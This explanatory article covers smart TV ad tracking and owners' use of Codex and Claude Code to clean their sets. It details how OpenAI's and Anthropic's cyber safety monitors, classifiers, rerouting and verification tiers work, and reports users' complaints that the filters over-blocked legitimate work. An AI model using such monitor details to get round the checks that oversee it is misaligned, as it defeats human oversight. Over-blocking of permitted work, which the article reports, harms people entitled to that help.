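# Codex and Claude Code blocks on smart TV reverse engineering, October and November 2026

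## Smart TV advertising and the tools used against it

In the autumn of 2026, people using the AI coding agents Codex (made by OpenAI) and Claude Code (made by Anthropic) to remove advertising from their smart TVs, or to work out what the sets reported about them, began to get refusals, warnings and account bans. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, described Claude Code users whose requests to take software apart had triggered "safety checks". An X user known as log4j, who had used Codex to study Samsung TVs, reported being banned by OpenAI for "cyber abuse", and other Codex users reported warnings or restrictions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming.

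Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by examining it, without its maker's design documents or source code. Hobbyists have done this to consumer electronics for decades. Televisions attracted them in 2026 because the sets show ads that owners did not ask for, and because many track what owners watch to target those ads.

### What a television earns after the sale

A smart TV runs an internet-connected operating system, and the company that controls that system can sell advertising for as long as the set stays in use. Roku, an American company, makes one such system, which runs on its own televisions and plug-in streaming players and on sets that other manufacturers build under licence. Roku's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, reports the hardware separately from what Roku sells through it, which the company calls its platform. In 2025 the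 hardware brought in $592.4 million and cost $674.4 million, a gross loss of $82.0 million. The platform brought in $4,144.9 million and cost $1,988.4 million, a gross profit of $2,156.4 million. That is about $26 of gross profit on the platform for every dollar of gross loss on hardware, or roughly $24 a year for each of the 90 million or so households that use the system.

Roku takes the loss deliberately. It tells investors that it sets device prices to add households, which it expects to bring in platform revenue, and it discounts heavily before the winter holidays.

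Besides advertising, Roku's platform revenue includes a share of the subscriptions that viewers take out through Roku and the sale of branded buttons on remote controls. Its gross profit excludes research, marketing and administration, which cost $2,080.0 million in 2025 and brought its operating result down to about zero. Not every maker sells its hardware at a loss. TCL Electronics earned a gross margin of 16.8% on large displays in 2025 and 56.4% on its internet business, according to Huxiu's *一位开发者让电视服用了Claude，这是它系统发生的变化* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Vizio, which Walmart bought for $2.3 billion, looked more like Roku. Its devices had made a gross loss while advertising and services supplied the profit, according to Wood's *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (2026), a study for the product-testing site RTINGS.

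Roku sells ordinary video advertising inside programmes. It also sells advertising in the operating system: panels on the home screen, sponsored backgrounds, and billboards in the animated city that serves as a screensaver. Advertisers pay for targeting as well as space, and the operating system helps with this because it lets Roku see which apps a household installs and what it searches for. A television can also identify the picture on its screen, even when it comes from an aerial or a games console.

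### How a set recognises a programme

The technology for this is automatic content recognition (ACR), which works much like Shazam, the phone app that names a song from a few seconds of sound. *Watching the Watchers*, a Northeastern University study from autumn 2026, reports that 82% of US households have a television capable of ACR.

The set first takes snapshots of the picture, the sound or both. It then usually reduces them to a fingerprint, a short code computed from the content so that the same scene yields a matching code on any television. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) reports from the makers' documents that LG's system captures a frame every 10 milliseconds and Samsung's every 500. The sets combine captures before sending them. UC Davis, where several of the study's authors work, describes a fingerprint that covers everything shown over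 an interval such as the past minute.

The set sends the fingerprint to a server, which compares it with a library of fingerprints from known films, advertisements and live channels. A match shows what was on and when. Over weeks the matches build up into a viewing history, which the operator uses to place the household in audience segments. One segment might be people who watch a lot of football and have recently seen several car commercials. Advertisers buy access to a segment. The operator may also share the viewing data with other companies or sell it.

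Companies sometimes point out that the television sends only a code. Anselmi and colleagues do not think this makes the data anonymous, and it is hard to see how it could, since the server exists to turn the code back into a title. They also found that logging out of the television's user account did not materially change the traffic. They suspect that the system identifies the set by its advertising ID or IP address instead.

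### Measuring the traffic

To test when ACR operates, Anselmi and colleagues put a Samsung and an LG television in both the UK and the US and routed all the sets' internet traffic through a computer that recorded it. Scripts operated them in hour-long experiments, each covering one of six uses, from an idle home screen to a laptop or console plugged into the HDMI socket. The researchers repeated every use with the owner logged in and logged out, and with tracking accepted and refused. They identified ACR traffic by looking for servers with "acr" in their names and checking that the televisions contacted them at regular intervals.

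The table shows how many kilobytes passed between the TVs and the ACR servers when the owner was logged in and had accepted tracking. Samsung TVs contact several ACR servers, but the table includes only the one that the researchers thought received fingerprints. A dash means that they recorded no traffic.

| Use of the television | LG, UK | LG, US | Samsung, UK | Samsung, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
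| Idle on the home screen | 264.7 | 215.3 | – | – |
| Broadcast channel by aerial | 4,759.7 | 4,583.2 | 440.9 | 184.4 |
| Maker's own free streaming channels | 262.8 | 4,948.3 | 8.5 | 176.6 |
| Netflix or YouTube app | 264.3 | 214.9 | 8.6 | – |
| Laptop or console by HDMI | 4,296.5 | 4,125.0 | 204.8 | 148.5 |
| Screen cast from another device | 266.2 | 240.4 | 30.3 | – |

In the UK, using the LG set purely as an HDMI monitor produced about sixteen times as much ACR traffic as leaving it idle. ACR does not seem to track Netflix or YouTube, perhaps because of copyright or because the streaming companies want to keep audience figures to themselves. The TV makers' own free channels produced heavy traffic in the US and very little in the UK, which the researchers tentatively attribute to different agreements with the companies that supply the programmes.

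When they refused tracking, the traffic to ACR servers stopped completely, in both countries and on both brands.

Two years later, *Watching the Watchers* cast doubt on that last result. It reports 5,943 automated experiments, with ACR on and off, covering twelve televisions and eight operating systems that run about 95% of US smart TVs. After the opt-out, Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets still sent traffic consistent with ACR, according to a summary by the anoni.net community, *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026). The two studies may not conflict, because they used different sets, software and methods. The Northeastern team identified ACR servers by watching which ones responded to what was on the screen, a test that can catch a server whatever its name. Wood ran separate tests in 2026 and found that opt-outs worked where the traffic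 was clearly identifiable, which leaves the other cases unresolved.

Encryption limits all of this work. An observer on the network can see how much data a television sends, to which server and when, but not what the data contains. The 2024 team acknowledged this limit and said that a direct look would require reverse engineering the television's operating system or bypassing its locks, which they called challenging and did not attempt. In October 2026, log4j attempted it on a Samsung set and published a series of claims about what the software does.

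### The Texas cases

US authorities have objected to ACR for almost a decade, mainly over consent. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued Vizio in 2017 for tracking viewers who had not agreed to it. The biggest recent effort is in Texas, where Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL. According to State AG Report's *Texas AG Strikes Samsung Deal over Smart TV Data Collection*, the complaint against Samsung alleged that the company tracked viewing across apps, cable and connected devices without informed consent, in breach of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Texas also said that unclear set-up screens steered people into switching ACR on, and that switching it off required going through several menus.

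On 5 January 2026, Judge Benjamin N. Smith granted a temporary order that barred Samsung from using the technology. He withdrew it the next day after discovering that the court had already scheduled a hearing on the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Judge Granted Paxton TV Spying Victory by Mistake* (2026). That same day, the Texas Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Major Win by Stopping Samsung* (2026) announced a victory and accused Samsung of capturing screenshots every 500 milliseconds without viewers' knowledge or consent. Samsung's own guide for advertisers gives the same interval, so the dispute was over what viewers had known and agreed to. On 9 January, after the hearing, Smith refused the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Defeats Texas' Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026).

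Samsung settled on 26 February. Under the agreement, it must stop collecting ACR data without the express consent of Texas consumers, and must promptly update its televisions with disclosures and consent screens (Zuberi, 2026, *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection*). Samsung can still collect ACR data from anyone who consents. The settlement ended the case before a court could decide whether Samsung's earlier practice had broken the law.

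LG settled on similar terms in May, and the National Law Review described the cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL as still pending. Private plaintiffs have fared worse, at least against Sony. In November a federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims in a proposed class action but allowed two common-law claims to proceed, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*.

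The default has apparently changed since 2024. Anselmi and colleagues wrote that year that owners were opted in by default during setup. According to the anoni.net community, Samsung, LG and Amazon told the technology site The Verge in November 2026 that ACR is off by default, and Roku said the same of its equivalent in the US. Owners still have no easy way to check whether the switch in the menu works, because the traffic that would show this is encrypted.

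### What a coding agent does

A chatbot can describe how to get rid of a home-screen advertisement, but the user must carry out each step, copy back any error message and ask again. A coding agent carries out the steps itself. It runs programs on the user's computer, reads their output and uses the result to choose the next step, until it finishes the task or gets stuck.

On a television, a coding agent mostly saves labour. Huxiu reported that a developer, Gathin, gave Claude Code the model of a Xiaomi set. The agent connected to the set over the home network, switched off 25 system components and wrote a plain home screen to replace the original. This was one of several television clean-ups that went viral that autumn. The method was not new in principle, and the underlying tool is more than ten years old. But a television has hundreds of components with unhelpful names, and somebody has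 to work out which ones show advertisements, which report viewing and which the set needs to start. Few owners would spend a weekend on that, but an agent can do it in much less time and without their attention.

The AI company's position also changes, because its model is now sending commands to a device and the company has only the user's word for who owns that device.

### Three kinds of work

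Reports from that autumn use "reverse engineering", "hacking" and "decompiling" rather loosely. Koebler, for instance, puts removing television advertisements under "reverse-engineering" or decompiling, alongside reviving gadgets that their makers had abandoned. People did three kinds of work on their televisions, which differ in whether they change the set and whether they require defeating a protection.

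Gathin's clean-up hardly counts as reverse engineering, because it uses a setting the maker supplied and bypasses no protection. Televisions that run Android include the Android Debug Bridge, a developer setting that programmers use to test their apps. Once the owner has turned it on, a computer on the same network can list the installed components and disable them. This changes the software the set runs, but a disabled component stays in storage, and the owner can normally re-enable it. Huxiu points out that the method does not remove the commercials, pause advertisements and subscription pop-ups inside streaming apps. It also does not work on Samsung and LG televisions, which run Tizen and webOS instead of Android.

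A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and the maker ships only those instructions. A decompiler works backwards from them to something close to readable source, usually without the original names and comments, so the reader has to infer what each piece is for. This used to take specialists months or years, and it is where AI models have made the largest difference. Decompiling doesn't change the television, because the work happens on a copy of its software. Anyone can get a copy of a publicly downloadable app without defeating a protection, but firmware, the software built into a device, may be encrypted, and then someone has to get past the encryption first. Decompiled code also has limits as evidence. *Researcher raises alarming privacy concerns about Samsung TVs, even those without mics* (Sood, 2026) notes of log4j's claims that a function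 can exist in the code without ever collecting or sending anything.

Root access is full control over a device's operating system, which makers normally withhold from owners. It lets a person inspect the system while it runs, replace parts of the firmware and, in some cases, read data before it is encrypted. log4j reported gaining root access to a 2025 Samsung television before examining its software. Where the maker offers no official route, gaining root means exploiting a flaw in the set's defences. This necessarily defeats a protection and alters the device, at least by changing who controls it.

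A single request can pass through all three. Suppose an owner asks an agent to remove the advertisements from a set that has no suitable developer setting. The agent may start by listing apps, then decompile the firmware to see where the advertisements come from, and finally look for a flaw that would give it root. The owner's request has not changed, but any flaw the agent finds is probably present in every set of that model, and an attacker could use it too.

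## How OpenAI and Anthropic came to filter hacking requests, February to September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the AI companies had spent months deciding how much help their models should give with security flaws of every kind. They were thinking mainly of company networks and critical infrastructure. OpenAI introduced its filters with a new coding model in February. By early April, security researchers were complaining about similar blocks in Anthropic's Claude Code.

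### OpenAI's "High" rating

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex agent. In *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, Goldman (2026) called it a solid advance over rival systems. It was also the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts models by how far they could help someone cause severe harm and requires safeguards for those at the higher levels.

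Under the framework, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do either. It chose the rating as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests and the company could no longer rule out the ability.

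GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on two of those tests. The two models did equally well on professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden string. On CVE-Bench, a set of real weaknesses in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. The newer model improved more on the Cyber Range, a collection of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. It solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

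One of the newly solved scenarios required reverse engineering. The model had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use what it learned to break in. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without that help, and OpenAI counted the result among the "meaningful capability jumps" behind the rating. However, Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of realistic multi-stage attacks.

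### What OpenAI counted as risky

Much hacking work is dual-use, meaning that the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. OpenAI divided such work by risk. Low-risk dual-use requests are legitimate or educational but could plausibly help an attack if the answer were misused. High-risk dual-use requests involve complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an agent, large-scale scanning, or the use of attack tools against hardened systems, without stealing data or destroying anything. OpenAI treated harmful actions against someone else's systems, such as malware or password theft, as a separate category outside dual-use.

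OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk requests and to refuse harmful ones. According to the system card, logged-in users have the high-risk capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. But the card also says that OpenAI trained the model to hold back high-risk detail and built a monitor to block it. An ordinary user could hardly have worked out from this whether Codex would answer a given high-risk request.

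OpenAI was worried about sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption, and concluded that it could best assess this risk by looking at whole operations instead of single actions. But its monitor evaluates only one prompt or one answer at a time, so OpenAI tried to compensate by also tracking each account's risk over time.

### The path of a flagged request

The monitor is a cyber classifier, an automated filter separate from the main model's judgment, and it works in two stages. A fast model first checks only whether the text concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of the text that does. A second model then reasons about which of OpenAI's categories the flagged text belongs in and whether the user may see it. The monitor checks the agent's actions as well as the user's words, so the steps an agent takes to carry out an innocent request can presumably trigger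 it.

At first, OpenAI sent flagged requests to a weaker model. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a developer's blog about Codex, the whole request went to GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send everything from that account to GPT-5.2 until the user obtained verified access or the measure lapsed. The user got slower answers and weaker code, and also more refusals, because GPT-5.2 was stricter about anything close to security.

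By the time of GPT-5.6, in the summer, Codex handled many flagged requests more openly. According to an OpenAI help article, the user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks. The answer continues if it passes the check. If it fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown". The user can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use the extra check. OpenAI promised that Codex would not switch models silently through this control. Codex still rerouted some requests, since a later support article lists messages about a fallback model.

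If an account sends a run of requests that the system considers risky, OpenAI may apply the extra check to everything the account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, including requests unrelated to security. This broader check ends when recent activity falls back below the threshold, but new flags extend it, so OpenAI gives no fixed duration. OpenAI stresses that a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken its rules.

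OpenAI may also warn the user, restrict access to the strongest hacking capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. According to the system card, it uses a strike system, with automated analysis of flagged sessions and human review in certain high-risk cases. It weighs the user's apparent intent and the possible harm, and may act on dual-use work if it sees signs of malice or a pattern of escalation. The company called these measures "relatively coarse-grained" and expected its monitoring to flag some important and valuable uses.

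OpenAI's API, which lets programmers build its models into other products, has different safeguards from Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose traffic crosses certain thresholds can temporarily lose all access to the model. If the organisation has not given each user a separate identifier, one person's activity may cut off everyone. If it has, OpenAI can cut off that person alone, after human review and warnings. For organisations whose data it does not retain, OpenAI can also stop individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. Access presumably returns after the seven-day period mentioned in the documentation, and customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for it back sooner.

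### The February misflagging

Problems began within a week of the launch. On 12 February, a paying Codex user posted *Ask HN* (2026) on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The user wrote that Codex had worked well since the morning but suddenly became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The user turned on the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A follow-up in the same thread reported that the rerouting had returned even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

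In another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, a commenter said a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake. The commenter said the bug appeared to be fixed and most people could keep using GPT-5.3-Codex without doing anything. The commenter did not speak for OpenAI and did not say how many users were affected.

A complaint in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a passage that appears to quote OpenAI. According to the passage, which doesn't mention a bug, users could regain the model by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to add notices to Codex to tell people when it was rerouting them. The bug may explain why OpenAI flagged the wrong people, but they had to read logs to find out because OpenAI had released the filter before the notices were ready.

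### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had expected its filters to flag legitimate users, so on the day it launched the model it also launched *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a verified access programme that loosens the filters for people and organisations it has approved. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or from someone about to attack it. Knowing who sent the request may help to distinguish the two. OpenAI warned in the same post that its measures might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated the classifiers.

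Individuals could join the programme by verifying their identity, and anyone who often used the high-risk capabilities had to join to keep using them. The system card lists the work the programme supported, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and malware reverse engineering. It does not mention reverse engineering an ordinary consumer product.

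On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests and offered only to vetted users. Vaughan listed reverse engineering of binaries (compiled programs, such as the software in a television) among its capabilities and noted that the standard models restricted this work.

GPT-5.5 followed shortly afterwards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* listed binary reverse engineering, malware analysis and checking that a patch works among the tasks for which approved users would meet fewer refusals. The safeguards would still block stealing passwords, deploying malware and exploiting third-party systems. A separate OpenAI help article appears stricter, because it groups malware analysis and reverse engineering with the higher-risk work meant for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists.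 OpenAI may mean to separate studying a program from proving that an attack on it works, but the article does not say so explicitly.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests. When a user asks for a program that demonstrates a published vulnerability, ordinary GPT-5.5 flags the chat or offers a safer alternative, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the program. When the user then asks to test it against a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead.

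None of this bans reverse engineering, which is consistent with what Gogineni later said about Codex. But permitted activities can still set off the filter, and OpenAI's list implies that people without approval should expect more refusals when they try reverse engineering.

By the autumn OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak Access and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. According to an OpenAI troubleshooting article, individuals need a paid plan, stricter login settings and a physical security key. Existing individual members had until 1 October to comply. OpenAI does not approve anyone under 18, and the programme is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI also withdrew access from some individual Blue accounts because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked those users to apply again.

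GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refused approved Blue members less often, but GPT-6 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the user had Red access. OpenAI later applied the same restriction to both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI, even approved members get the ordinary filters until someone enables Daybreak for the request.

Under its framework, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model, "Critical", one level above the "High" rating of GPT-5.6 Cyber. The API documentation says that models at either level have additional automated safeguards, and does not describe a separate filter for Critical models. The visible change was in who could use the model. All Red organisations could use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they needed further approval for GPT-6 Cyber and had to connect from approved network addresses.

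### Claude Code in April

Anthropic's filters became publicly known through error messages in early April, when people who used Claude Code to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) found that it had stopped doing work it had done days before. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the error message referred to "violative cyber content". If earlier parts of a conversation had triggered the filter, Claude Code might reject even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again.

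The site also reported two stranger cases. The developer Theo said Claude Code returned an error when asked to analyse its own source code, and a user complained on the code-hosting platform GitHub that Claude Code's agents failed when they encountered security-related material in a codebase.

Tim Becker, one of the researchers whose sessions stopped, argued that the filter caught the wrong people. Becker believed that serious attackers run models on their own machines and would not waste an undisclosed flaw by typing it into a public service. That may well be true of the most careful attackers, but the argument applies less to those with fewer resources, for whom a hosted model may be the best one available. Later that month, the head of Vercel, a web-hosting company that had just been breached, strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers but did not name a model.

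Anthropic acknowledged on its help page that the new protections might flag some legitimate defensive work and vulnerability research, and it offered an exemption request form. The exemption process became the Cyber Verification Program when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described triggering the filter that month after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. The error message pointed to the program. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days later but warned that ransomware remained off limits.

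The message also suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, a model dated May 2025, if the refusals continued. Claude Code left that switch to the user, whereas Codex had switched to an older model automatically in February without telling the user.

### The safety margin

Anthropic published the fullest account of the filters in the summer, in a description of the classifiers on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The description sorts requests into four categories, and the most important boundary is between prohibited work and high-risk dual-use work.

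Prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware and other malware, denial-of-service attacks or data theft, help attackers much more than defenders. High-risk dual-use requests are part of the daily work of security professionals, who imitate attackers to test systems. Anthropic's examples of this category are penetration testing, bypassing a login, developing exploits and privilege escalation, which means gaining more control over a system than its settings allow. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the wording of a request is poor evidence of either.

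Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block both high-risk work and banned uses such as extortion or denial-of-service attacks, so an ordinary user would have noticed no difference between the two categories. Anthropic described the block on high-risk work as provisional, until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. Verified access can open up much of the high-risk work, but it does not lift the ban on the other uses.

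Anthropic treated finding vulnerabilities as a special case because it wanted defenders to be able to do it. It aimed to block only "high-uplift" finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find. This is a sensible measure of how much an attacker would gain, but it is an odd rule for users, because someone who asks an agent to look for flaws can hardly know in advance how hard the flaws will be to find.

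The remaining categories are low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work, such as debugging and general network administration. Anthropic expected to allow many low-risk requests but admitted that it blocked "a large fraction" of them because of what it calls the *safety margin*. Any classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so Anthropic sets the boundary some way inside the harmless side. The safety margin consists of the requests between this boundary and the dangerous material. Anthropic blocks them, although it would prefer to allow many of them.

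A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through and stops more harmless ones. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin wider than those of previous models to be more confident that the classifiers would catch harmful uses. It was especially concerned that someone might get past the safeguards and use Fable 5 to find kinds of flaw that no other model could find. With the wider margin, a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic decided in advance to accept the resulting false positives, which are harmless requests blocked because they fall within the margin.

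### The Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic's programme had a single level of access and covered Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Claude Sonnet 5. On 6 October, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and extended it to a newer generation of models, starting with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Neither list includes a Fable model, so users affected by the wide safety margin on Fable 5 had no listed way to narrow it by verifying and would have had to use a different Claude model.

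Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers malware analysis, incident response, and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Anthropic intends it for independent researchers, open-source maintainers, and bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for a reward. Individuals on a paid plan can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

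Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development and is open only to organisations. Applicants must supply evidence such as professional certifications or a record of published vulnerabilities, and at most 75 people in each organisation may use it. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews their applications with the US government.

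Even approved users should expect some refusals and blocks on allowed work, Anthropic says, while it refines the safeguards.

### Complaints and error rates

By the end of April, Vaughan could point to dozens of user reports on Codex's GitHub page that the filter had flagged legitimate work. One user had been tidying the interface of a program with no security element, another was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third was reworking a video-downloading tool that used the user's own login cookies. Vaughan quotes the reply from OpenAI's side, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier".

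The complaints continued after GPT-5.6 arrived. In July Vaughan (2026) listed more, including one from a user doing defensive security work who called the Codex app "operationally unusable". Another user reported on 11 July that Codex had flagged authorised defensive work on code stored locally. Vaughan observed that the filtering disproportionately affected security professionals and infrastructure engineers, who most needed help with defence.

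If the users described their work fairly, these reports show that the filter caught harmless requests. They don't show how often this happened, because people whose requests go through have no reason to report it. The reports also come from people working on software. The closest example to a hardware hobbyist's problem in Vaughan's April post is an entry for programs that read binary file formats, which Vaughan thought the classifier might mistake for reverse engineering. That explanation is partly guesswork. Vaughan describes the classifier as matching patterns, while OpenAI describes a second stage that reasons about content.

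OpenAI has published figures for that second stage, but only from a test it filled with borderline requests and attacks that had got past an earlier version. Of the user prompts that the monitor flagged, 37.1% were high-risk or harmful, as were 24.1% of the model answers it flagged. It flagged 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged and 88.8% of the answers. Most everyday requests are much easier to judge, so these figures don't give the monitor's false-positive rate in everyday use.

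OpenAI wrote that it had given priority to catching dangerous exchanges and that its measures would sometimes block low-risk use. It also recognised that false alarms harm security, because they give reviewers more to sift through and can delay the detection of real attackers.

Neither OpenAI's API documentation nor Anthropic's description of Fable 5 gives a rate for how often the safeguards affect live traffic. OpenAI writes only that it expects them to affect "a small portion" of it.

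Users who thought OpenAI had wrongly blocked a request could give feedback on the answer, but this did not immediately lift any checks on their account. For repeated blocks, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* directs users to send customer support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

### Where reverse engineering fell

The table compares the two companies' arrangements as they affected someone using a coding agent.

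| | OpenAI (Codex) | Anthropic (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|
| First blocks reported | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Use of a weaker model | Automatic at first, later also offered as a choice | Suggested in the error message |
| Verified access for individuals | Trusted Access, later Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Reverse engineering in the rules | Fewer refusals for approved users working on binaries | Malware reverse engineering listed as benign, other kinds not named |
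| Published error figures | Precision of 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for answers, on hard test cases | None for Fable 5 |

Neither company mentions televisions in its rules, so an owner had to work out which category a task fell into. Switching off components through a television's developer setting looks most like ordinary IT administration, which Anthropic classes as benign and OpenAI would presumably treat as low-risk at most.

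Anthropic's position on decompiling is less clear. It lists the reverse engineering of malware as benign but does not mention the software in a product that someone has bought. Even for malware, an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the classifiers might interrupt analysis by people who had not joined. Anthropic excludes video game modification from the scope of its cyber classifiers. Modifying a television seems similar, but Anthropic does not list it as an exclusion.

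Gaining root access by exploiting a flaw clearly falls within Anthropic's high-risk category. Since October the tier that covers exploit development has been open only to organisations, so a hobbyist could not get Anthropic's approval to write such an exploit for their own television. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rules kept the exploitation of third-party systems blocked even for approved users, but Daybreak accepts work on systems that the user owns, operates or has permission to test. An owner would say that the television is theirs, but its maker might see an attack on the software differently, and OpenAI's rules do not specify whose view counts.

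## Owners use coding agents to clear their televisions, September and October 2026

In the best-known television clean-ups of that autumn, the owner turned on a developer setting that the maker had provided, and the agent worked through it without attacking the set. None of these clean-ups needed root access or a decompiler, unlike most of the work that people later reported as blocked.

### The first clean-ups

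On the morning of 27 August, Mert Cobanov, an AI engineer at Refik Anadol Studio, opened the developer options on an Android television and told Claude to connect to it and "debloat" it, or clear out software that slows it down. Claude deactivated apps, installed a simpler home screen and shortened the animations. Cobanov posted about the television on X that day and also made a website to help other owners debloat theirs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer uses Claude Code to debloat Android smart TV*, published on 2 September, the television ran more smoothly than when it was new.

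Owners wanted faster televisions as much as they wanted to get rid of advertisements. Many televisions have slow processors and little memory, and software updates tend to make them slower. Ansub Khan, a YouTuber, had Claude rebuild an Android television's home screen and measured a rise in free memory from about 370 MB to between 600 and 650 MB, Huxiu reported. Khan published the method as a project called TV Detox.

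Owners could already do much of this without AI. In *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?*, Mehta (2026) mentions older tools for removing unwanted apps from Android televisions, and free replacement home screens that hide the clutter. But owners had to find these and learn to use them. Another X user, Ryan Doyle, sent Claude Code a link to his television and asked whether it could hack the device. The agent helped him switch off unwanted apps and speed up the menus. In *«Меняется только оболочка»* ("Only the shell changes"), Леви (2026) points out that the "hack" used Android's standard developer tool.

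The first warning came on 27 September, well before the craze peaked. In *Why letting Claude clean your TV's bloatware isn't the best idea*, Paul (2026) told Engadget's readers that an AI bot might crash their television.

### Gathin's television

On 17 October the developer Gathin posted on X about an afternoon spent working on their parents' Xiaomi television, which had been showing an advertisement before anyone could get to Netflix. Gathin described the work as vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI model in plain language and letting it write the code. The post had 8.4 million views a week later, according to *CleanYourTV gains 30,900 GitHub stars by removing Google TV home screen ads* (Rijo, 2026).

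*Claude Code Stripped the Ads Off a Xiaomi TV in 90 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gathin gave Claude Code the TV's model number and that removing the ads took 90 minutes.

Gathin published pictures of the home screen before and after. The old one had a large sponsored banner for an investment product above rows of streaming apps, top-selling films and items trending on Google. The new one is black, with a greeting, a clock and four apps.

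The post said that the agent had "removed" 25 Xiaomi software packages, but in the instructions that Gathin published the same day, the agent disables packages and uninstalls nothing. It first records the television's installed packages and current settings. It then disables the packages that show advertisements, promote content or report on how people use the set, along with apps the maker preloaded. Last, it installs a new launcher, the program that draws the home screen, and makes it the default. A restore script can reverse all of these changes.

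The television still ran Xiaomi's version of Android, and the streaming apps worked as before, with their own advertisements. Rijo notes that a software update could bring the home-screen advertisements back. Switching off a package that appears to report viewing does not prove that the set has stopped reporting it. Checking that would take traffic measurements like those Anselmi and colleagues made.

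### CleanYourTV

Gathin published CleanYourTV on GitHub, with the prompt, the launcher's source code and notes on the problems they had run into. An owner turns on the developer setting, fills in the television's model in the prompt, pastes it into a coding agent, and approves the connection on the screen. The prompt works with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Other owners then contributed lists of packages that could safely be removed from their own models, so later users did not depend entirely on the agent's guesses about what each package was for.

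Gathin works in developer relations at 0G Labs. CleanYourTV's instructions list "0G Private Computer", apparently one of the company's products, as one way to run Claude Code. The project describes itself as independent of any television maker or platform, which can be true even if it brings Gathin's employer some publicity.

CleanYourTV cannot run on Samsung, LG or Roku sets. The project's website, Gathin's *CleanYourTV*, instead has a guide to turning off most of the tracking on them. Some people built their own versions for other systems, including a launcher for LG televisions that Mehta mentions.

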